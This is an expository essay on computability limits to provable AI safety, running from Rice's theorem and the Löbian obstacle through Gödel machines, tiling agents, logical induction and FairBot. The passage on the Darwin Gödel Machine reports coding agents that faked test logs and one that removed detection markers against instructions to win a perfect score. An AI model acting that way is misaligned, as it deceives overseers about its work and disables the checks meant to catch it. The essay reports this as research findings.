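Yudkowsky often heard that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its code to remove any constraint. Being able to change one's goals is not a reason to do so, as the example of Gandhi shows. Computability theory offers more serious objections, most of which rest on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

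Rice's theorem is about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. It states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem applies to "never outputs the number 7", for example, but not to "has fewer than a thousand lines", which anyone can check by counting the lines.

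"Never does harm" seems to be such a property too. Suppose that someone had written a checker, C, that labels every possible agent correctly as "safe" or "unsafe". Anyone could then use C to solve the halting problem:

1. Choose any program p and any input x.
2. Write an agent that runs p on x in a sealed simulation, where p can affect nothing, and that does something harmful if p ever finishes.
3. Give the agent's code to C, without running the agent.
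4. If C outputs "safe", p runs for ever on x. If C outputs "unsafe", p halts.

Since no program solves the halting problem, C can't exist. The argument works for any definition of harm under which at least one action is harmful and running the simulation is not.

The theorem rules out a universal checker, but a builder doesn't need one, because they can choose to write a program that is easy to reason about. For example, an agent could run an arbitrary program p for at most a million steps, then output "right" if the result is "right" and "left" otherwise. Without understanding p, we can prove that this agent only outputs "left" or "right", so if both outputs are harmless, the agent is too. Proving safety is harder in practice because a useful agent needs many more possible actions, and many of them are harmless in some situations and disastrous in others.

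A checker could also have a time limit, approving an agent only if it finds a proof of safety within a day and rejecting everything else. If its axioms and its definition of safety are right, it never approves a harmful agent, although it rejects many safe ones. That could be a serious problem for a company whose best system fails the check, but Rice's theorem doesn't imply that the rejected systems are the most capable.

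Some individual programs are safe even though a given set of axioms can't prove it. Suppose an agent searches through everything that follows from the axioms and does harm only if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the agent never does harm, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms can't prove this. Stronger axioms can prove it, and nobody has a reason to build such an agent.

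Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because they have finite memory. A computer that receives no input and returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever, so in principle one could find out whether it halts by watching it for long enough. But a computer with only 300 bits of memory has about 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, the finite problem is as hopeless as the infinite one, and the solution to both is to write programs that people can reason about.

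### Predictors too complex to find by proof

In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a computable predictor could be as simple and powerful as Solomonoff's uncomputable one. In the paper, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time and data it uses.

Legg started from the diagonal argument against computable predictors and asked how long a program has to be to defeat a given predictor. The program only has to run the predictor and output the opposite of each forecast, so the sequence it generates is hardly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor learns every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to 10,000 bits, it still can't learn the sequence that contradicts it. That sequence must therefore have a complexity above 10,000 bits, and the predictor must be nearly as complex. In general, a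 predictor that learns all sequences with a complexity of up to n bits must have a complexity of at least about n bits.

Such predictors do exist. Of the programs up to n bits long, some number h produce output forever. A predictor with the number h built into it can run all the programs side by side and wait until h of them have produced enough symbols. It then predicts using one that agrees with the data so far. Eventually only the programs that run forever are left, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. Writing down h takes about n bits, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. No program can compute h for every n, so no general algorithm can build these predictors.

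Legg then proved that beyond some value of n, nobody can find such a predictor by proof. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs from some set of axioms until it finds one that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to n bits, then prints that predictor. Say the axioms and the search code take up 5,000 bits, and n is a million, which takes only about 30 more bits to write down. A program of 5,030 bits would then print a predictor whose complexity has to be about a million bits, which is impossible by the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. So if the axioms prove only truths, the search can never succeed. For reasonable choices of axioms and machine, Legg put the limit "in the order of 1000" bits, about as much information as 125 typed characters.

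Legg inferred that the development of very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". This would also apply to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict their rewards. It fairly describes how AI later developed, but the theorem doesn't explain that development very well. Legg also proved that one simple predictor learns every sequence that a program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps for the nth symbol, apart from some initial stretch. The sequences that require complex predictors keep exceeding this limit, which is already about 10^30 steps by the hundredth symbol. Legg called such sequences "practically impossible to compute". The simple predictor is far too slow to use, so the main obstacles to learning are time and data, which the theorem assumes are unlimited.

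Goertzel raised a related concern in 2010. An AI might contain more information than any set of axioms people could understand, so people would be unable to follow proofs about many of its properties. But a proof doesn't have to describe everything inside a program. For example, a proof that a library catalogue returns books in alphabetical order can hold no matter how many books the catalogue contains.

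The same reasoning limits what Legg's theorem implies about Friendliness. One might prove that an agent always takes the action that its predictor rates best for a given goal, without proving that the predictor is accurate. Yudkowsky had this kind of proof in mind, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Legg also sketched a more direct argument against provable Friendliness on a blog in 2006, but it failed. Any such argument has to account for conditional proofs, which show that an AI is safe if it is powerful, without showing that it is powerful.

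Hibbard used Legg's work for a different purpose in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, which turned prediction into a game between two agents. The paper derived a similar result, that agents with enormous resources end up in an arms race for computing power. Software experiments gave evidence of the same arms race between agents with more modest resources. Hibbard considered this arms race relevant to the ethics of AI, and a proof about one program's goals would not remove that danger.

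### Claims that containment is impossible

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the reduction from the halting problem to the containment of a dangerous AI. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, so a containment system that always foresaw harm would have to foresee the effects of any program, which is impossible. They also argued that there is no general method for deciding whether a machine is superintelligent.

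The title overstates the theorem. A containment system can cut the AI off after a fixed time, or block every action it can't show to be harmless, without predicting everything the AI might do. Such a system might make the AI useless, or the AI might persuade someone to let it out, but the theorem doesn't address either problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues have a good reply to the point that builders can choose their program. A general-purpose AI takes requests, so even if its own code is easy to reason about, a user can ask it to run a program p and then do something harmful. Such requests, one for each p, recreate the whole family of agents used in the reduction. Still, the AI can refuse the harmful part of the request without knowing whether p halts.

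In *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but propose building AI systems only from operations already proven to be aligned. They would also require every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

The halting requirement achieves less than the title suggests. A machine can do plenty of damage before it halts, and deciding whether a program is safe can be as hard as the halting problem even when the program always halts. For example, a program could receive a number t, run another program p for t steps, and do harm if p has finished by then. It halts on every input, but it is harmless on every input only if p never halts. With fixed limits on both running time and input size, a checker can try every case, but inputs of 100 bits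 already allow about 10^30 cases.

The proposal therefore depends mostly on building from proven parts, which is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2006. The proof must also cover combinations of those parts. For example, a program that reads private files and a program that sends email may each be harmless, but together they can leak secrets.

Yudkowsky wanted a program that would preserve its goals while rewriting itself, which creates a further difficulty. The program would have to accept the proofs of a successor that uses the same axioms, but a consistent set of axioms cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Unlike Rice's theorem, this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, applies even to programs designed so that their properties can be proved.

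## Can a self-rewriting machine prove its successor trustworthy?

In September 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hutter's colleague at a Swiss institute, described a machine that rewrites its own program once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He called it a Gödel machine because its proofs are about the machine itself. People on the mailing lists now had a specific design to argue about. In October 2004 Yudkowsky argued that such a machine would have to prove something that no consistent set of axioms can prove, and researchers have since found only partial workarounds.

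### The Gödel machine

The machine that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes starts with two programs that run side by side. The problem solver acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for proofs about the whole machine. Besides ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, its axioms describe:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the hardware's memory
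- the machine's complete initial code, including the proof searcher
- what the designers know or assume about the environment
- the rewards, the costs of computing, and the utility function, such as the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life

AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to a fixed length. The Gödel machine instead tries out programs that write proofs, and gives the shorter programs more time, so it can find a long but regular proof fairly early. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as one that adds an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference, so no invalid step can get in. The search goes on until it produces a proof of the "target theorem":

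utility(run this rewrite now) > utility(keep the present program and go on searching)

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber claimed that every such rewrite is globally optimal. The right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of everything the searcher would find later, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement that would prevent a bigger one. Suppose the machine earns a reward of 1 per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left. One rewrite would earn 2 per cycle but delete the proof searcher. If the present searcher would find a rewrite worth 3 per cycle after another 100 cycles, waiting is worth 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800, and rewriting now is worth only 2,000. The target theorem is false here, so the machine should not be able to prove it. A rewrite that earns 2 per cycle and keeps the searcher is worth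 100 × 2 + 900 × 3 = 2,900, so the machine should make that one at once.

This optimality is weaker than it sounds. The theorem compares a rewrite only with what the same searcher would have found by waiting. Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still prove false statements, so the axioms need to be true as well. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, and that in some contrived environments it can never prove a target theorem. He thought this need not worry anyone, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

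People do many things without proofs, however. In *AI reflection problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong after the 2011 Singularity Summit, one participant noted that a Gödel machine couldn't even tentatively use RSA encryption without a proof that nobody can break it. Another asked whether the machine would ever make its first rewrite. If pulling a lever gives the maximum reward, the machine can easily prove that always pulling it is best, but then it adopts that strategy immediately and never improves its prover. In harder environments, the best strategy may be uncomputable, or the axioms may be too weak to prove that it is best. The participant found no convincing reason in Schmidhuber's writings for the search for a proof to ever end in such cases.

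### The argument of October 2004

In his message to the AGI list and SL4, Yudkowsky considered a self-rewriting machine that replaces its proof verifier, the part that checks proofs. He argued that the machine must first prove that any statement the new verifier accepts is true. He connected the difficulty of proving this with a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

Michael Roy Ames, an SL4 member, didn't see why this was a problem for a real AI. People don't "go 'up in flames'" over such paradoxes, he wrote, because they accept a reasonable level of doubt and move on. An AI's designers could set that level as low as they liked. Ames also thought that an AI should test its new ideas against the world, as scientists do, because a change can be provably correct under the AI's axioms and still be useless in practice. This is sensible advice for most engineering, but small doubts add up over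 many rewrites, which was Yudkowsky's reason for wanting proofs, and a test can come too late if the change has already corrupted the AI's goals.

Goertzel suggested that the machine could prove a weaker claim, that whatever the new verifier accepts is either true or something the old verifier would also have accepted. Dai thought Yudkowsky had misread Schmidhuber's paper. Dai argued that a new prover is meant to save time rather than prove new theorems, so the machine only has to show that both provers can prove exactly the same things, which Dai didn't expect to be difficult.

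Yudkowsky replied that Schmidhuber's machine has to prove that a rewrite raises expected utility, and that "the same, only faster" doesn't prove this. He imagined a machine whose initial program keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock. If each shock has a utility of −1 and the machine presses the button once a second, doubling its speed lowers its utility over 100 seconds from −100 to −200. To count the extra speed as an improvement, the machine has to assume that the system it is speeding up does more good than harm.

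In a companion paper also called *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber writes that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile, whatever the exact gain in utility. That is plausible if faster proofs lead to better actions. In the shock example, they don't, so the machine needs some way to prove which case it is in.

Yudkowsky also sketched a repair in which the machine would apply different tests to different parts of itself. It would rewrite most of its code only after proving, on the assumption that its verifier works, that the change would increase utility. It would replace the verifier only after proving that the new one accepts nothing the old one would have rejected. Some parts, such as the connection between the verifier and the rest, would have to stay fixed permanently, so the machine would no longer be fully self-modifying. Because he hadn't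 formalised the idea, Yudkowsky warned that it might contain "some catastrophic flaw". He also wanted more than a fix for one design. The AI he had in mind would be able to weigh up different foundations for mathematics, which a machine that can only copy its old standard of proof could never do.

Dai thought separate tests were unnecessary, because the axioms could be chosen so that the only way to prove a new verifier useful was to prove it equivalent to the old one and faster. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. Mathematicians know how to prove that some shortcuts in a chess program give the same answer as a full search. But if a shortcut only guesses well most of the time, the machine would have to prove that it is probably worth using, and Yudkowsky knew of no formal system for such proofs. Dai conceded that such a machine would miss many improvements and couldn't fix mistakes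 in its own axioms, including a carelessly defined utility function. Yudkowsky called this last point "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell".

Goertzel saw the missed improvements as a limitation of building AI around theorem proving. He thought a system that tolerates contradictions could reach conclusions its initial axioms would never lead to, though he admitted this had obvious risks. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction lets you prove any statement, and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI shouldn't reason that way. But he thought that believing both a statement and its opposite always indicates a mistake, and that proving more helps an inconsistent system only if what it proves tends to be true.

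Paul Fidika approached the question through Kolmogorov complexity. If n is much larger than the length of an AI's own code, the AI can't find the first string of n bits that no shorter program can print, for much the same reason that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. By a similar argument, the AI can't reliably recognise a better design that would solve the problem. Fidika concluded that a self-improving AI must rely on feedback from its environment, and that waiting for this feedback would prevent a very rapid rise in intelligence. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since an AI could become extremely capable without being able to find such strings.

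### Löb's theorem

Let T be a set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic, and let Prov(X) stand for the statement "T proves X". T can express such statements because a number can encode a string of symbols, and a proof is a string of symbols. With an arrow for "if … then", Löb's theorem is:

If T proves Prov(C) → C, then T proves C.

Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* illustrates the theorem with Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose someone proved within arithmetic that if arithmetic proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is correct. By Löb's theorem, one could turn that proof into a proof of the conjecture itself, even though it appears to show only that arithmetic is reliable on this question.

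The proof resembles a paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." If the sentence were true, Santa Claus would have to exist. But that is exactly what the sentence claims, so it appears to be true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb replaced truth with provability, which removes the paradox and leaves a valid argument. His proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to Prov(L) → C, and which one can construct by the same method that Gödel used for his unprovable sentence. It also relies on three facts about T:

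- **Fact 1.** If T proves X, then T proves Prov(X), because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
- **Fact 2.** T proves that if Prov(X → Y) and Prov(X), then Prov(Y).
- **Fact 3.** T proves every case of the first fact, so it proves Prov(X) → Prov(Prov(X)).

Now suppose that T proves Prov(C) → C. The following steps produce a proof of C, and steps 1 to 4 are an argument that one can carry out within T:

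1. Assume Prov(L). Since L is equivalent to Prov(L) → C, it follows that Prov(Prov(L) → C).
2. By Fact 3, the same assumption gives Prov(Prov(L)).
3. By Fact 2, these two results together give Prov(C).
4. T proves Prov(C) → C by supposition, so C follows. T therefore proves Prov(L) → C.
5. But Prov(L) → C is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By Fact 1, T proves Prov(L).
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves C.

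The theorem holds for false statements too. If T proves that 1 + 2 = 5 is true whenever it is provable in T, then T proves 1 + 2 = 5. So if T proved Prov(C) → C for every statement C, it would prove every statement, including contradictions. A consistent T can prove Prov(C) → C only for statements C that it can also prove.

### Why the chain of successors runs out

Suppose that an agent takes an action only after proving from T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses the same axioms and the same rule. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a faster successor will think of things that the agent hasn't. *Understanding Trust*, which comes up again below, calls this requirement the Vingean Principle: the agent must be able to trust its successor without predicting what the successor will do. The natural argument is:

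1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The obstacle is the second step, which infers that an action b is safe from the fact that T proves it safe. If T proved this inference valid for every b, then by Löb's theorem T would prove "b is safe" for every b, including the disastrous ones, and the agent's rule would no longer protect anyone. An agent with consistent axioms therefore can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

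Stronger axioms allow only a limited number of rewrites. Let T1 consist of some axioms T0 and the further axiom that whatever T0 proves is true. An agent that uses T1 can carry out the second step for a successor that uses T0. Yudkowsky had already noticed the problem in 2004, in a passage that Fidika quotes, where he wrote that the Theory-1 prover would write a Theory-0 prover, which would be "unable to approve any further rewrites". An agent that starts with a hundred such layers can make a hundred rewrites, each time to a weaker system. Adding a system with the axiom that whatever any finite layer proves is true doesn't remove the limit, because the agent's first successor has to use a particular finite layer, which again allows only a finite number of rewrites.

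Dai's proposal avoids the second step, at least for the verifier. The statement "The new verifier accepts exactly what the old one accepts" compares two programs, and it can hold whether or not what they accept is true. If the two programs are identical, the statement is trivial. Some participants in *AI reflection problem* concluded that Dai had solved the problem seven years earlier. One of them objected that the machine could copy its prover but not its rule for acting on what it proves, because the machine can't show that actions based on those proofs are good without assuming that its axioms are consistent.

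The Gödel machine avoids part of this difficulty by comparing a rewrite with its present program, since both rely on the same axioms. The same participant noted the odd result that the machine might rewrite itself into a program it would refuse to build as a separate machine. Dai had answered Yudkowsky's original question about verifiers, but the question that mattered for Friendly AI was whether an agent can justify trusting a successor's decisions, and equivalence doesn't settle that.

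### Tiling agents

MIRI's first long paper on the problem appeared as a draft in June 2013. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had worked on it with Paul Christiano and Mihaly Barasz at two workshops. Yudkowsky presented the draft in a post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which defines an agent as "tiling" if it approves successors very similar to itself, with the same goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

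One partial workaround is an endless sequence of systems, each of which proves that the next can be trusted. However, the agent's successors still get weaker at every step.

Another escape, known as parametric polymorphism, keeps the axioms the same. It adds a symbol κ (kappa) to the agent's language for some number of future steps, without specifying the number. The agent may then trust its axioms in a restricted way:

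If T proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

Suppose the agent needs to prove that no harm will occur in this step or the κ steps after it. Its successor will act only after proving the same thing about its own step and the κ steps after that. The agent can't assume that the full conclusion of the successor's proof is true, but it can conclude that the successor's step and the κ − 1 steps after it will be harmless. Together with the agent's own step, these are all the steps the agent has to prove harmless. If κ is 0, the agent only has to check its own step. The successor uses the same axioms and the same rule, so the argument also works for every later successor.

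The designers want a proof that no harm will ever occur, but each agent proves safety only for an unspecified, finite number of steps, κ. The agent also has to express its goal in terms of κ, which is easier for "avoid harm" than for a goal such as "cure this disease eventually".

Goals of the second kind show why the restriction is necessary. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found that giving agents an axiom of trust in their future versions is too powerful and can justify terrible decisions. For example, an agent might have to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. It reasons that its successor will act only after proving that somebody will press the button, and that the successor's proofs are trustworthy, so there is no need to press it now. The successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever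 presses the button, which researchers call the procrastination paradox. With κ, the agent would have to prove that somebody will press the button in this step or within the next κ steps. It can't put the task off, because κ might be 0.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left two larger problems unsolved. One is how to handle probabilistic reasoning. Their agents reason with proofs, which stay valid whatever the agent learns later. But a probability can fall when new evidence arrives, so an action that looked good to a successor may look bad to an agent with different information. The other is what standard an agent with limited computing power should use to choose actions. It can't find the best one, and a rule that accepts any action above some threshold is too weak, since it also accepts a successor that only just meets the threshold. Yudkowsky thought Schmidhuber's rule, to switch whenever the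 new program is better than the present one, was underspecified.

One critic of the paper asked why this model should matter, when one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions according to which settings win more games. The critic guessed that there might be 10^10 equally plausible models, and thought that promoting rational thinking would reduce the risk from AI more cheaply. Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. That description is far from enough to build Deep Blue, but he thought anyone who couldn't give it was confused about chess. He also argued that a definite model lets people see exactly what is missing, as AIXI had.

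That is a fair defence of studying the problem, but it doesn't resolve the critic's doubt about whether real AI would resemble the model. Modern AI systems turned out to be more like the chess program, since they adjust numerical parameters according to results and don't prove theorems about their successors.

Agents that reason with probabilities can avoid Löb's theorem itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility. Their agents follow Dai's updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation they would face.

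In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy has the same outward effects without any rewriting. If utility depends only on outward effects, the second policy is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in a single calculation, so no part of it has to trust another.

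If the agent makes each decision separately, it may have reason to distrust its own choices. Suppose that an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button and can't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It may therefore choose red both times, and would do better if it could rewrite itself to choose green. To prove that the agent won't want to change itself, Demski and colleagues have to rule out such situations by assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". Yudkowsky's reply to Dai in 2004 had relied on the same assumption, that the system works.

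### Testing in place of proof

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built a working self-rewriting program by dropping the proof requirement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent's own code is software too, so it can edit itself. The language model stays fixed, and only the code around it changes. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following cycle:

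1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its failures on coding tasks, proposes an improvement, and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

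The archive keeps weaker agents because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to a better design later. The Gödel machine, by contrast, keeps a single program and changes it only after proving a gain.

After 80 cycles, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. On Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes that helped included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that generates several solutions and chooses the best. Versions without the archive, or with a fixed procedure for making the changes, improved less.

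The experiment also produced the kind of failure that worried Yudkowsky. Some agents claimed to have run tests on their code when they had not, and wrote fake logs that showed the tests passing. The researchers then had the system try to reduce these false claims, which they detected using special markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector no longer found its false claims. The researchers discovered this because the archive let them trace each agent's changes. They ran all the agents in an isolated environment with time limits.

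Testing also has a statistical limit. If a rewrite introduces a fault that shows up once in 1,000 tasks, a test on 200 tasks has only about an 18% chance of triggering it. The post on *Tiling Agents* argued in 2013 that average scores on test problems are unsuitable for changes that could corrupt an AI's goals, for this sort of reason. But the Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself within weeks, while nobody has built a Gödel machine that reaches a useful rewrite by proof in an open-ended environment. For coding agents in an isolated environment, where a bad rewrite does little harm, Ames's 2004 advice worked.

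Schmidhuber contributed to a successor, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), which found that an agent's own benchmark score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. The system therefore judges an agent by the results of all its descendants. This brings back part of the original target theorem, which counts everything that a rewrite will lead to, but the new system estimates this from samples, while Schmidhuber's original machine needs a proof.

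*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method beyond programming to tasks such as reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Skill at these tasks doesn't automatically make an agent better at editing its own code. The researchers therefore combined the part that does the task and the part that edits the agent's code into a single program that can rewrite both, and they still judge the changes by benchmark scores rather than proofs.

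## What did the work on self-reference lead to?

Attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle produced two lines of research that people now pursue for other reasons. One is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The other is about programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate, a problem where Löb's theorem helps.

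### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

The tiling agents of 2013 reasoned only with proofs. That same year, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz asked whether a system that reasons with probabilities could know its own probabilities.

Exact knowledge of its own probabilities leads a system to a contradiction. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the system gives G a probability below 0.5". If the system gives G a probability below 0.5, such as 0.3, it can be certain that G is true, so the probability should have been 1. If it gives G a probability of 0.5 or more, it can be certain that G is false, so the probability should have been 0.

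Christiano and colleagues avoided the contradiction by allowing an arbitrarily small error. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b, they required only that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Such a system has access to each of its probabilities to any finite precision, but not necessarily to the exact value. It can give a probability of exactly 1/2 to G, which asserts that its own probability is below 1/2. The system then assigns probability 1 to the claim that G's probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but only 1/2 to the claim that it is below 1/2, because that claim is G itself. Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single assignment of probabilities can meet the requirement for all sentences. The reflective oracles of 2015 also rely on leaving the borderline case open.

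The result shows only that such an assignment exists. The assignment gives every theorem a probability of 1 and every refutable sentence a probability of 0, and no program can compute these probabilities. A real reasoner hasn't had time to find most of the proofs.

### Prices for unproven statements

Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of π can reasonably assign a 10% probability to its being 7, even though arithmetic determines the digit. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what one knows. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI defined what it means to handle such uncertainty well.

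"Logical Induction" describes a market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so the share's price acts as a probability. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proven statements, the market sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader is any reasonably fast program that chooses its trades based on the prices, but a small change in price must never cause a sudden jump in its trades. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every outcome that the proofs so far haven't excluded. The market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

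This definition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning in the long run, though a logical inductor can make such mistakes for a while. If shares in a sentence and in its negation cost $0.90 together, a trader can buy one of each and gain a certain $0.10. If the market kept charging $0.30 for "this digit is a 7", a trader could sell these shares repeatedly and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of $0.20 per share.

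The algorithm that sets the prices works as follows on day n:

1. It runs the first n traders from a list of all possible traders.
2. It limits each trader to a budget, so that none can lose more than a fixed amount.
3. It adds up all their trades, as if a single giant trader had made them.
4. It searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

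Such prices exist because the trades change smoothly with the prices. Roughly, the algorithm can raise a price until the giant trader stops buying or the price reaches $1, where nobody can profit from buying. The tiny gains allowed each day add up to a finite amount, so no individual trader can gain without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved many consequences of the definition. The prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the market learns to price each one near $1 by the time it comes up in the series, even if the proofs take vastly longer to find. The market also learns to trust its own later prices. Roughly, given that its later price for a sentence will be above $0.90, its current price is at least about $0.90. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust for a proof-based agent but not for the market,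 because the market's trust is approximate and doesn't require a proof that every later price is right.

The algorithm is far too slow to run. If it tried ten possible prices for each of 100 sentences, it would have to search 10^100 combinations and might have to check each one against up to 2^100 ways for the sentences to be true or false. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no general limit on how long that is, so they don't show whether any particular price is reliable today.

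*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extended the idea from beliefs to decisions. In this theory, hypotheses compete by predicting rewards. A rational agent has to keep testing the hypotheses that predict more reward than it is getting, and follow those that lead to the rewards they predict. The theory covers games between agents that may each be too complex for the other to predict.

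### From the Golden Law to updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky's challenge to AIXItl in 2003 relied on his Golden Law, the principle that an agent should choose as if it were choosing for all similar decision processes at once. Like Dai, Hal Finney, another member of the Extropians list, objected that game theorists don't accept this reasoning. He compared the case to Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, one box contains $1,000, and a second contains $1,000,000 only if a reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the second box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.

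Yudkowsky (2003), in *Status of Superrationality*, replied that the Golden Law solves this problem too. The player should choose as if controlling the output of the mathematical object that the player's brain is running. The predictor's model of the player runs something similar, so the player should take one box. Yudkowsky thought Dai's statement of the rule was simpler. It compares the utility of the whole multiverse given that you choose A with its utility given that you choose B.

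Neither version settled what an agent should do with new information. In a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Once you have seen tails, paying loses you $100. Before the toss, the expected value of being someone who pays is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

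Dai's updateless decision theory, which he proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that year, recommends paying, because the agent would have wanted to commit to paying before the toss. An agent following the theory still judges a choice by its effect on the whole multiverse, including the worlds that its observations have ruled out.

Such an agent has to work out what would follow if its own program gave a different output, which is a question about mathematics. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and acts on the first proofs it finds about what each choice would earn. If it takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in logic because its condition is false. An agent that finds a proof of this statement first will take the $5, which makes the statement true. Löb's theorem shows that such proofs can exist. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to the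 agent's possible actions, but this doesn't define what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Two programs that look for proofs

Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program receives the other's code as input. If neither person could do better by submitting a different program, the pair is a program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two people had already proposed this program in the 1980s, one in the programming language BASIC and the other as a mathematical formula. Their versions would have defected against each other, because any difference in the code, even an extra space, is enough to end cooperation.

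LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, describe a sturdier program called FairBot, which they developed at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each one's search for a proof seems to depend on the other's. Vladimir Slepnev had shown in an unpublished draft of 2012 that they cooperate. Let A stand for "the first program cooperates" and B for "the second program cooperates", and let T be the axioms that both use:

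1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so T proves Prov(B) → A.
2. The second cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so T proves Prov(A) → B.
3. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. T therefore proves Prov(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves "A and B".

Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate. If the axioms prove only truths, FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The two programs can be written in different languages and can even use somewhat different axioms, because the argument depends on what the programs do, not on their code.

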